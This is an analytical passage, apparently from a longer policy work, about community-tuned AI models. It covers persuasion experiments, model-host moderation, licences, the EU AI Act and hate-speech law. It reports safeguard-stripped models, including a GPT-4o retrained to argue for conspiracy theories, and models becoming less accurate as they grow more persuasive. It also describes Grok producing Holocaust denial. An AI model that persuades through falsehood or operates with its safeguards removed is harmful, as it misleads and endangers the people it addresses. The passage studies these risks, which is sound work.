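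Raters of the same sex, race or political camp didn't agree with each other much either. A church would face the same problem if its elders and its young wives rated the marriage adviser's answers differently. It could keep both sets of ratings, go with the majority or drop the disputed examples, and each choice would probably produce a different adviser.

Community models could still be strongly slanted, even though the differences between these groups were small. The participants in each group shared a demographic label rather than a creed, and nobody tried to teach the models a doctrine. Rozado got a clearly partisan model by choosing examples that pushed it in one direction.

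### What one conversation can do

In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found that people who wrote about social media with an autocomplete tool that favoured one view moved towards that view. Later researchers let people talk to a model instead.

For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each talked to a version of GPT-3.5 with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none. Hidden instructions produced the slant. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who consulted the liberal model gave education 5.0 points more and cut public safety by 6.6.

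People who use a community model usually lean its way already, so the most relevant participants are those whose model matched their politics. In both parties, these own-side models moved participants' budgets further in their party's direction than the neutral model did. The other task dealt with obscure policies, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder. Here own-side models made people less favourable to the other side's policies but no more favourable to their own side's. The largest average budget changes came from opposing models, so the figures don't support Fisher and colleagues' statement that own-side models produced even stronger shifts.

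About half of the participants who used a slanted model recognised the slant, and it seems to have influenced them as much as the others. The sample is too small to rule out that recognising the slant gave some protection, but the result is a reason to doubt that a label alone would protect users.

*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason for doubt. The study randomly assigned voters to chatbots that argued for one of the top two candidates in recent American, Canadian and Polish elections. The chatbots persuaded voters even though the voters knew that the AI would try to. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, more than television-style adverts usually do.

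In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report a much larger test, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. This is some evidence that a conversational adviser has more influence than a newspaper column. But in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

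Tailoring messages to the individual, which many people fear, did little in either study. In the larger one, giving the model details such as the user's age, politics and starting opinion added less than half a point on average. But those details are much less intimate than what a wife tells a marriage counsellor.

The Science study also tested whether a group with modest equipment could build a highly persuasive model. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight models on 9,000 successful conversations, the method closest to what a church would do, and found no significant gain in persuasiveness. Having a model write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and a second model pick the one most likely to change the user's mind worked better. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger version of GPT-4o.

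University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes its lead author as saying that very small models "can be fine-tuned" to match the big ones. This describes the method loosely, because it also used a second model, a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 extra conversations. A well-funded party could do something similar, but a congregation probably couldn't.

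Another paper with the same lead author, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

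### Facts, true and false

The AI systems seem to owe their advantage to writing more. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI sent 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted very well how persuasive it was. A regulator worried about persuasion could therefore limit the length of a model's replies without judging any doctrine, but users who want thorough answers would be worse off.

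A model's claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In the Science study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the study with debaters, whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was false.

Nature Asia (2025) reports that in all three countries Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-wing candidates, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. A conservative group might therefore get a less accurate model than it asked for. The experiments were about candidates, so they don't show whether this also happens with religious teaching.

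In four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. The first experiment comes closest to testing a realigned model, because it used a copy of GPT-4o retrained to remove its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. Ordinary GPT-4o, without the retraining, followed its instructions about as often and raised belief by 11.9 points.

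Three of the four newer models in the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, also mostly followed their instructions. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to support it. So a developer can build in resistance, at least to instructions. The study didn't test whether that resistance survives when someone retrains an open-weight model.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points and left its arguments against the theories about as effective as before. This supports Kazeev and Phan's argument for a minimum standard of accuracy. But the model could still mislead people with true statements by leaving out context or putting suggestive facts side by side, much as the invented news writer does.

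When a second conversation rebutted the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had before the first one. The models that raised people's belief also made them only slightly more willing to post publicly in favour of the theory. Both findings favour rebutting a bad model rather than banning it, as long as the rebuttal reaches the same person. Anna has a sister who can give her one, but Ruth has nobody to do this.

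### What the experiments leave out

The table compares results from immediately after a conversation with later results. Points are on a 100-point scale, except in the budget task, where they are percentage points of the budget.

| Experiment | What the AI did | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues | Answered with a hidden slant | Budget shares moved by up to 6.6 points | Not measured |
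| Lin and colleagues | Argued for a candidate | 3.9 points among likely Trump voters | About a third of the effects left after more than a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, Science | Argued for a policy | Up to 11.8 points for standard models | 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect left after a month |
| Costello and colleagues | Argued for a conspiracy theory | 13.6 points (safeguards removed) | Reversed by an immediate correction |
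| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert persuaders | Argued for a policy | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

The last row has the longest follow-up, and most of the effect had gone by then. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk to 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. But the participants had only one or a few conversations, then returned to their usual mix of friends, news and arguments. A member of a strict church who consults its AI adviser every week returns to people who agree with the adviser. Repetition might sustain the effect, or she might get bored and stop listening. Participants in these experiments didn't use a model for long enough to show which would happen.

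The researchers also chose the model for each participant, whereas Anna installed the adviser herself because she trusts her church. Her choice could make the adviser more influential, or less influential because she already agrees with most of what it tells her. It is hard to guess which, since Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade but frequent users were harder to persuade. Their participants were also undecided about the theories, so the study doesn't show how the same model would affect a committed believer.

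Most of these models were instructed to persuade, and most participants were adults paid to discuss public questions. The participants did not include anyone deciding whether to defy a husband, or a thirteen-year-old using a school tablet. People can also change a political opinion for a morning with little consequence, but a woman who refuses a job faces consequences even if she changes her mind within a month.

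### Reinforcement, conversion or little effect

If research showed that community models mainly reinforce what believers already think, defenders of free realignment would be content, since strengthening a shared faith is much of what a church does. It is Anna's own business if she becomes surer of her beliefs. But if Ruth's husband becomes surer that he should decide for her, Ruth needs truthful answers about the law and conversations he can't read even more. Reinforcement would be most dangerous in the movement that hunts apostates, because it doesn't need converts if it can make its current members willing to act.

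If the models instead converted many outsiders, and the conversions lasted, a community could no longer defend its model as its own affair and would have to appeal to free speech. Lasting conversions would also matter to the capacity condition for refusing tools to the intolerant, since a small party could gain votes it now lacks. But outsiders' models could convert a church's members just as well, so the elders would have more reason to block other assistants, and Ruth would gain more from being able to use one.

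If the models had little effect on either group, restrictions meant to stop persuasion would lose most of their justification, and so would a church's complaint that secular chatbots are luring its young people away. Some objections would remain because they don't depend on persuasion. A lesson can make a gay pupil miserable without changing his opinions, and a model can reject job applicants without convincing them of anything. A small average effect could also hide a large effect on a few isolated people.

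At present, the evidence best supports the view that tuned models change readers' opinions substantially for an hour, and that most of the change is gone within months. The evidence that they reinforce opinions readers already hold comes mainly from one small experiment with an old model. It would be a mistake to base a ban on the immediate effect, or to treat its fading as proof that daily use is harmless.

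### A study that could decide between them

Researchers would need a religious community that is about to introduce an AI adviser and agrees to do so in stages. A lottery would decide which congregations get it this year and which get it next year. The congregations that wait would show what happens when members can ask only their minister and relatives.

The congregations that start this year would have two versions of the same open-weight model, one tuned to the church's teaching and one that leaves decisions to the user. Members would first say which version they prefer. Half would then get their choice, and a lottery would assign versions to the other half. Comparing people who wanted the same version but received different ones would separate the model's effect from differences between the people who choose each version. Outsiders from the same towns would get a version by lottery.

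After a year, and again six months after everyone in the study lost access, the researchers would ask about beliefs. They would also ask women whether they had taken a job, had money of their own and knew their legal rights. Each spouse would answer separately and in private. The researchers would need to fix in advance what counts as each result:

- Reinforcement: members who already agreed with the church become surer, or act on its teaching more often, than similar members with the other version.
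- Conversion: outsiders who disagreed at the start adopt the church's view and still hold it at the last interview.
- Little effect: the differences in belief are reliably smaller than, say, two points out of 100, and women's decisions about work and money hardly differ.

Such a study would need roughly 2,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference, if people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. It would need more because members of a congregation influence each other, though adjusting for people's starting opinions would reduce the number.

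Researchers also couldn't ethically assign a child to a tutor that condemns homosexuality, or a wife to an adviser that hides the law from her. They could instead follow schools that introduce the tutor at different times for their own reasons, and survey pupils anonymously about their wellbeing. Women in Ruth's position would be hard to reach, because a husband who controls the internet connection can also control the survey. Researchers might have to look for them later, among people who have left the community.

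## Licences, model hosts and online services as means of enforcement

If a community model does enough harm to justify a restriction, someone has to enforce it. Most of those who could do so today are private companies, and some have much more control than others.

Suppose a nationalist movement downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it to tell people that Roma don't belong in the country and that employers should turn them away. It uploads the new weights to a model host, a site that stores models and distributes them to the public. It also rents servers so that people without suitable computers can talk to the model, releases an app through the app stores, and sets up a social-media account where the model answers anyone who tags it. The original developer, the host, the server company, the app stores and the social network could each try to stop the movement.

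### What the developer's licence forbids

Once a model's weights are public, the developer's main remaining control is the licence, which lets people use the model on certain conditions. Developers also train models to refuse hateful requests, but built-in safeguards don't reliably survive modification.

The OpenRAIL family of licences lets anyone use and alter a model except for listed purposes. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reports that Hugging Face, the best-known model host, promoted these licences, and that their share of the models on its site rose from 0.54% to 9.81% between September 2022 and January 2023. Meta attaches its own list of forbidden uses to its Llama models. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, with a very short usage policy.

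| Licence | Operative words | The movement's model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRAIL-M, as used for the image generator Stable Diffusion | No use "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", or to discriminate on "legally protected characteristics or categories" | Forbidden |
| Llama's use policy | No "harassment, abuse, threatening, or bullying of individuals or groups of individuals", and no promotion of discrimination in jobs, credit or housing | Forbidden, at least when it tells employers to turn Roma away |
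| gpt-oss (Apache 2.0 and usage policy) | Users must "comply with all applicable law" | Allowed wherever the law allows it |

OpenAI does not make its red lines against persecution a condition of using gpt-oss, so it would have no contractual ground to object where the movement's message is legal.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the Open Source Definition, wouldn't count the OpenRAIL or Llama licences as open source. Under the definition, a licence "must not discriminate against any person or group of persons" or keep anyone from using the program "in a specific field of endeavor". An open source licence therefore can't bar the movement from using a model to discriminate. One practical reason for the rule is that programmers who share code don't agree on which uses are bad, so somebody who combined a hundred components might have to satisfy a hundred moral codes. One licence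 that Gorwa and Veale mention requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil", and the movement would readily agree to that because it considers its own aims good.

Licence restrictions can also work against liberal values. The licence for Baichuan 2, a language model from China, forbids users to break Chinese law. An unregistered Chinese church that turned the model into a marriage adviser might therefore breach the licence, however liberal the advice.

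No language model developer is known to have enforced a licence because of a tuned model's values. The nearest case came in August 2023, when Hugging Face removed a model that let users make the Chinese leader Xi Jinping sing whatever they liked. Its staff cited the licence of the underlying voice software, which prohibits "religious and political activities". Gorwa and Veale couldn't tell whether the complaint came from the software's author, a state or somebody else. The file list in Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* labels the notice as coming from the author, so a developer probably did enforce the clause. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a Hugging Face co-founder also cited the company's rule against impersonation without consent, yet similar models of Joe Biden stayed online. The case is a poor precedent for protecting minorities, since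 the same clause would forbid a chatbot that campaigned for Roma rights.

To enforce a licence directly, a developer would have to find the movement's model, prove a breach and perhaps sue anonymous people in another country. Asking the host to remove the model is much easier. Either way, the movement could start again from a model with a permissive licence.

### How Hugging Face restricted GPT-4chan

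A host can act without going to court. Hugging Face did so in June 2022 with Yannic Kilcher's GPT-4chan, although it changed its mind twice within days.

Kilcher contacted Hugging Face before he released the model with his video on 3 June. According to The Gradient, Lewis Tunstall, who worked at the company, later said that the feature for restricting access to a model hadn't been ready, and that Hugging Face should probably have asked Kilcher to wait.

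Three days later Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder and chief executive, joined the discussion that KCramer had started on the model's page. He called the posting on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said the company would have tried to discourage it. But after a lot of internal debate, Hugging Face had decided to keep the model, provided that Kilcher's video and documentation warned about its problems and visitors couldn't try it out on the page. Delangue thought it was useful to see what such training does to a model and how the result compares with other models. He also hoped it would help researchers study sites like 4chan, whose text is sometimes already in the training data of large models.

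Other users replied that the model had already been downloaded over a thousand times, and that disabling the demonstration did not stop people from running their own copies. They asked Hugging Face to take the model down until it could restrict access. On 7 June the company instead quickly released a first version of "gating", which makes users meet conditions before they can download a model. Mellor quotes Delangue as saying that the technical team in Paris started on it as soon as they woke up.

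Soon afterwards Hugging Face disabled access to the model altogether. The company said in its notice that the model was intended for research, so using it to generate harmful content on sites that prohibit bots was a misuse. Tunstall explained that the company had found no licence or gate that would restrict the model to research. Gorwa and Veale agree that gates are weak, because Hugging Face doesn't check the contact details people enter, and suggest that gating may be "friction theatre".

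Disabling access probably kept many curious people from trying the model, but Hugging Face could do nothing about copies that others had already downloaded or posted elsewhere.

### What the host's rules cover now

Hugging Face had no content policy when GPT-4chan appeared. It wrote one that August but set no principles for models until June 2023. The current policy dates from April 2025, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page last captured in October 2026 by ConductAtlas, an archive of company terms. It restricts "content promoting discrimination or hate speech", harassment and demeaning behaviour, according to the extract in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. Hugging Face can remove a model or suspend the account behind it. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists milder steps for a model that users flag as high-risk, such as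 showing it less prominently or asking the owner to gate it or make it private.

These rules give the host grounds to remove the movement's model. Gorwa and Veale point out that a host can judge a model by its intended use, by past misuse, or by what people are likely to do with it. If the movement advertises its model as telling the truth about Roma, the host can remove it based on the advertisement alone. But if the movement describes it as a "national history assistant", the host has to wait for evidence of misuse or test the model, and both require staff.

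Enforcement also depends on somebody complaining. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that a report against a model opens a public discussion. This makes the company's decisions easier to follow, but a Roma woman who reported the model would be accusing the movement in front of its supporters. After Lauren Oakden-Rayner criticized GPT-4chan, she received transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned.

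The number of altered models makes consistent enforcement difficult. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) identified 8,608 repositories, or model pages, on Hugging Face whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that somebody had weakened the model's safeguards. The search terms included "roleplay", so some of these models may be fairly harmless. The count is also weak evidence of ideology, because removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily teach it to condemn anyone.

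Hugging Face's recent decisions mostly concern sexual images and hacking rather than values, but they give some idea of how it enforces its rules. In July 2025 the news site Transformer sent the company links to models for making fake pornography of real people. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed some of them. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that nearly a year later, most of the users Transformer had identified still seemed to have accounts, although some or all of their models were gone. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* reported that the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others online.

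The company therefore seems to act mainly on models that journalists bring to its attention. A model that condemns Roma in Slovak might stay up for years because no reporter has tried it.

If the host does remove the model, the movement can upload it elsewhere. Civitai, a host for image generators, banned models of real people in 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, and volunteers built a site where people could find the copy of each deleted page. Some extremists plan for removal. According to Small Wars Journal, the Nazi project FuehrerLLM was to be decentralized and might have raised money in cryptocurrency. Both measures would have made it less dependent on any one host or payment company.

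A model host also has nothing to remove if nobody changed the weights. For example, the party behind the news writer has no reason to upload its collection of documents to a host.

### Servers, app stores and social networks

Most of the movement's followers won't download a model, so the movement needs servers to run its chatbot. The company that rents out the servers can cancel the contract if the customer breaks its terms, which commonly forbid promoting violence or other serious harm. The company loses only one customer by cancelling, but finding out which customer is breaking the terms is harder. A company that rents out bare computers doesn't normally look at what runs on them, and other customers would object if it started. An inference provider, which runs models for its customers and charges by use, at least knows which model it is running.

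Even then, providers may check very little. Hugging Face's Spaces are web tools that let visitors use a model without downloading it. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found that only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of moderating what the model produced. Hugging Face reportedly answered that it wasn't technically possible to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform. Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company, in a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), whether it had ever tried to do so.

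A movement that loses its servers can usually find others. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American right. Parler was offline for about a month and then returned with another host. A chatbot with a few thousand users would be easier to move than a social network, and a small model could run on a member's own computer.

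Apple and Google can refuse the movement's app. Apple has a clear ground for doing so, because its rules forbid "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content" about groups such as religions and races. Google removed Gab's app in 2017 for hate speech, but Gab carried on through its website, as the movement could. An app store can also bargain for changes. Apple removed Parler's app but let it back in after Parler agreed to stricter moderation on iPhones. Making the movement's app stop telling employers to reject Roma might do more good than a ban that sent every user to the unmoderated website.

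The social network has the best evidence, because it can read what the movement's account has posted instead of guessing how people might use a model. It can also do the most to keep the model away from outsiders, because an audience is harder to replace than a copy of the weights. When X banned Gab AI, Gab kept its chatbot but lost most of its access to people outside Gab. The movement could open new accounts or retreat to private groups, where it would mostly reach people who already agree with it.

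These companies can therefore do more about a model that addresses the public than about one that people use inside a community. None of them could do much for Ruth if the marriage adviser ran on a computer in her own house.

### Chatbots that rent their model

Suppose the movement had built its chatbot from a closed model and a system prompt instead of fine-tuning. Every question its users asked would go to the developer's computers. The developer could add a filter, change the model so that it ignored the prompt, or close the movement's account. The chatbot would stop working for everybody at once, because no user would have a copy of the model.

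In January 2024 OpenAI suspended the account of Delphi, a start-up that had used ChatGPT to build a bot imitating Dean Phillips, who was running for the Democratic presidential nomination. OpenAI's rules banned political campaigning, and Delphi took the bot down.

Closing the account would quickly and completely shut down that version of the chatbot, but the movement would still have its system prompt and could paste it into an open-weight model the same day. The answers might be slightly worse, and the movement would have to run the model itself or find a company willing to do so. Closing the account may therefore only lead the movement to use open weights next time. It is unclear whether a supplier could switch off Gab's chatbot, because its base model is unknown.

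The Phillips bot also shows the drawback of this control, since it disclosed that it was an AI and supported an ordinary candidate. OpenAI was entitled to keep its product out of election campaigns, but the same power would let a company shut down a reformist AI marriage adviser because its lawyers considered religion too risky.

### Fast decisions without an electorate

Hugging Face restricted GPT-4chan four days after its release, while Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took just over three years to decide whether to ban the NPD, a far-right party. A host's ability to act quickly matters if the movement's chatbot is sending people to a Roma family's house tonight. But the court's powers came from a democratic state, and Hugging Face's did not. Although its chief executive, Clément Delangue, answered critics on a public page, neither they nor 4chan's users had any say in who ran the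 company.

Governments can also put pressure on a private host. The code-sharing site GitHub has a fairly good procedure for handling government removal requests. It requires an official request that names the illegal content and the law it breaks. It tells the affected users, lets them appeal, limits the removal to the country that made the request where it can, and publishes the request. In 2021 a Beijing industry association asked GitHub to remove programs that imitated Xi Jinping's voice. GitHub apparently refused to remove them worldwide, since Gorwa and Veale found many still accessible from Europe.

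Hugging Face was less open about its own Xi models. It published one request with parts blacked out and published none for another model, whose name referred to Winnie-the-Pooh, a common joke about Xi. Hugging Face was also banned in China at the time, which it called "regrettable". Outsiders couldn't rule out that it removed the models to please the Chinese government, though none of this proves that it did. Users can now complain about a decision, but the policy also lets the company restrict kinds of content that it doesn't list. ConductAtlas notes that this clause sets no deadlines or notice requirements.

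Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could increase the pressure, because Nvidia needs American export licences to sell some of its chips abroad, and officials who disliked a model could use those licences to bargain. Senator Hassan's letter is easy to defend, since it concerned sexual images of women and children and asked for information. But the Missouri attorney general also began with a letter when he objected to how chatbots ranked Donald Trump.

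The more a company's refusal can limit a group's ability to reach the public, the more procedure the company should owe that group. A small host that turns the movement away hardly affects the movement's freedom to speak, so it needn't hold a hearing first. A company that ran the only practical way to reach the public would need a published rule, reasons and an independent appeal. Hugging Face falls in between, because a group can distribute a model without it but will find fewer users. Its rule against content that promotes discrimination is broad enough to cover the church's marriage adviser, and the church would deserve an explanation of why its model was removed when a video site could keep its sermons.

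## What the law can reach after the weights are public

Unlike a model host, a state can search an office, fine a company or imprison somebody, and in a democracy it does so under laws passed by an elected parliament. But neither a state nor a host like Hugging Face can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. How much a law can achieve therefore depends on whether it applies to the model, the person who alters it, the service that offers it, the words it produces or the decisions people make with it.

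### Duties on the model's developer

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the open-weight model a church might download, and AI systems, such as the chatbot the church builds with it. A company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market is the model's "provider" and must document how it made the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that releases the weights under a free and open-source licence can skip the documentation but not the copyright policy or the summary. None of these duties concerns the model's output about women or gay people.

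The Act places stricter duties on providers of the most capable models, even if the weights are open. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The provider must assess and reduce large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the rules, though providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act also lets the Commission order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. That would work for a closed model. The provider of an open model would have to stop distributing the weights, but existing copies would keep working.

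Unlike the Open Source Initiative, the European Commission accepts proportionate licence terms against uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights (*Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025). A developer could therefore forbid people to use its model for persecution and still benefit from the Act's open-source exemption.

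### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

A church that fine-tunes a model could become a provider too, but this is unlikely under the Commission's guidelines. The Commission counts somebody who modifies a model as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

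Suppose the church starts from an 8-billion-parameter model that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. That is about the scale of Llama 3.1 8B, the model Tam studied. The church has 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each and trains the model on them three times, for a total of 7.5 million tokens. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token.

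| Training | Tokens | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| The Commission's threshold (one third) | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| The church's fine-tuning | 7.5 million | 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP |

The church would have to do about 670,000 times as much training to reach the threshold, which would take more than three billion examples. Using a larger model wouldn't change this, because the computation for the original training and for the church's training would grow in the same proportion. If the church can't find out or estimate how much computation the original training took, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. For a model of this size, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, still more than 90,000 times what the church used.

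Rozado also used about 5,000 examples, enough to give RightWingGPT recognisably different politics. Changing a model's values takes so little computation that it will nearly always fall below a threshold based on computation. The Commission presumably accepts this, since it wants to spare most people who adapt models the paperwork. Its guidelines don't bind the courts, and it has said it may revise its approach.

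A lower threshold would achieve less than critics of community models might hope. Unless the model is one of the most capable, a fine-tuner who becomes a provider only has to document the modification, have a copyright policy that covers the new training data, and publish a summary of that data. The church would have to summarise its sermons and counsellors' letters, which might interest the adviser's users, but it wouldn't have to change the advice.

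The one-third test doesn't apply if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from its model's distribution and use. In that case, anyone who builds the model into a system and puts that system on the EU market counts as the model's provider, however little they altered it. But a church that gives its AI adviser away outside any commercial activity may not be putting it on the market.

### Banned practices and public services

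The Act's rules for AI systems are more relevant to community models. They generally exempt systems released under open-source licences, but *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick, calls this exception surprisingly limited. The relevant article, quoted in Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, doesn't exempt banned practices, high-risk uses or systems subject to transparency duties.

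Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to push people into seriously harmful decisions. It also bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. A marriage adviser that openly gives Ruth the church's opinion does neither. But if the church trained it to tell her falsely that she legally needed her husband's permission to work, and she gave up her only chance of an income, a regulator would have grounds to act.

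None of the bans targets an opinion. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, extends them from 2 December 2026 to AI systems that generate sexual abuse material involving children or intimate images of people who haven't consented. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that the new ban covers both systems built for this purpose and systems for which such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions.

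Parliaments could use similar wording against systems that foreseeably incite violence, but it would be much harder to apply. An inspector can often recognise a forbidden image by looking at it, but to recognise incitement, the inspector also needs to know who received the words and when, as in Mill's example of the corn-dealer.

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* confirms that the Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Chatbots must disclose that they are machines, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes machine-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that a machine wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The party behind the news writer would therefore have to label its several hundred stories a day or hire people to review them. But the label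 only has to disclose that a machine wrote the story, so the party could keep its own name in small type.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, covers hosts and platforms. They must let people report illegal content and must explain removals, and most platforms must also allow appeals. A church whose model Hugging Face took down in Europe would at least be entitled to an explanation. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights and public debate. Libnanews' *Grok* reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into how X had handled the risks of deploying Grok. The Act mostly leaves the definition of illegal speech to other EU laws and the member states.

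### Who speaks when a model writes

German law punishes incitement to hatred against national, racial, religious and ethnic groups, and public denial of the Nazi genocide, if the words are likely to disturb the public peace. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. France has banned public denial of Nazi crimes against humanity since 1990. Its law on incitement also covers hatred and discrimination based on sex or sexual orientation. The nationalist movement that used a chatbot to tell employers to turn Roma away would risk prosecution in either country. The offences mostly concern public statements, so a prosecutor would have an easier case against Arya's replies on X than against the same words in a private chat.

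In November 2025 Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus". The Independent's *France investigates Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims* reports that ministers called Grok's posts "manifestly illicit" and referred them to the Paris prosecutor, who added them to an existing investigation of X. Grok later retracted the claim, according to NDTV's *French Prosecutors Seek Charges Against Elon Musk's X Over Child Abuse Content*.

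In February 2026 investigators searched X's Paris office and summoned Elon Musk and former chief executive Linda Yaccarino for a date in April, when neither appeared. X denied wrongdoing, and Musk called the search a "political attack". In May the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). That step comes before any trial, and no court had yet decided whether anyone had committed a crime.

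Hendrix's *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (2026) includes a translation of the prosecutor's list of suspected offences, one of which is "contestation of crimes against humanity, facilitated by the artificial intelligence Grok". This wording treats Grok as a means but doesn't identify who denied the crimes. Grok can't stand trial, the user may only have asked a question, and nobody at xAI wrote or approved the answer. News reports describe the suspicion against X as complicity, but under French law complicity normally requires a main offence. French law can hold the publisher of online text responsible as the main offender, but only if the text was settled before the public saw it, which arguably excludes a chatbot's instant reply.

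xAI has blamed users in cases about images. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) describes xAI's lawsuit against a man it accuses of getting round Grok's safeguards to make illegal pictures. Blaming the user can be fair when the user deliberately defeats the safeguards, but it is less convincing when someone asks an ordinary question about history and the model produces the denial without being asked for it.

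Intent should often be easier to prove for a community model. If a movement trains a model on a thousand examples of Holocaust denial and connects it to a public account, the training file is evidence of what the movement wanted the model to write. If the movement only publishes the weights and a stranger uses them to post denials, the stranger is the more obvious defendant. The movement may have helped him, but a prosecutor would have to show that the movement knew enough about what he or people like him would do.

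### What American law leaves

Arya can legally generate Holocaust denial in Texas, and the US Congress probably couldn't ban it by copying the German law. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court protected even advocating violence, unless the speaker means to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. In 2012 it struck down a law against lying about military medals, so a general ban on false statements about history would probably fail too.

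The First Amendment also limits bans on models that express a particular view. *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992) arose after the city charged a teenager with burning a cross in a Black family's yard, under an ordinance against symbols that arouse anger on the basis of race, religion or gender. The state's courts had limited the ordinance to "fighting words", which the First Amendment doesn't normally protect. The Supreme Court still struck it down, because even within that category the city may not punish only the messages it dislikes. A law against models that teach wives to obey, but not against models that mock obedient wives, would have the same defect.

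The government could reply that a model's output isn't speech, a question the courts haven't settled. But such a law would still single out models by their message and limit what people may choose to read. Rules that apply regardless of content, such as a limit on how many automated messages an account may send, would have a better chance of surviving in court.

Laws against specific wrongs still apply. Activists who use a model to send town councillors hundreds of personal threats can go to prison. Since *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), prosecutors have had to prove only that the sender was reckless about whether people would take the words as threats. The Rabat test for incitement requires more than recklessness, so a group that lets its model send messages nobody has read is easier to prosecute for threats than for incitement.

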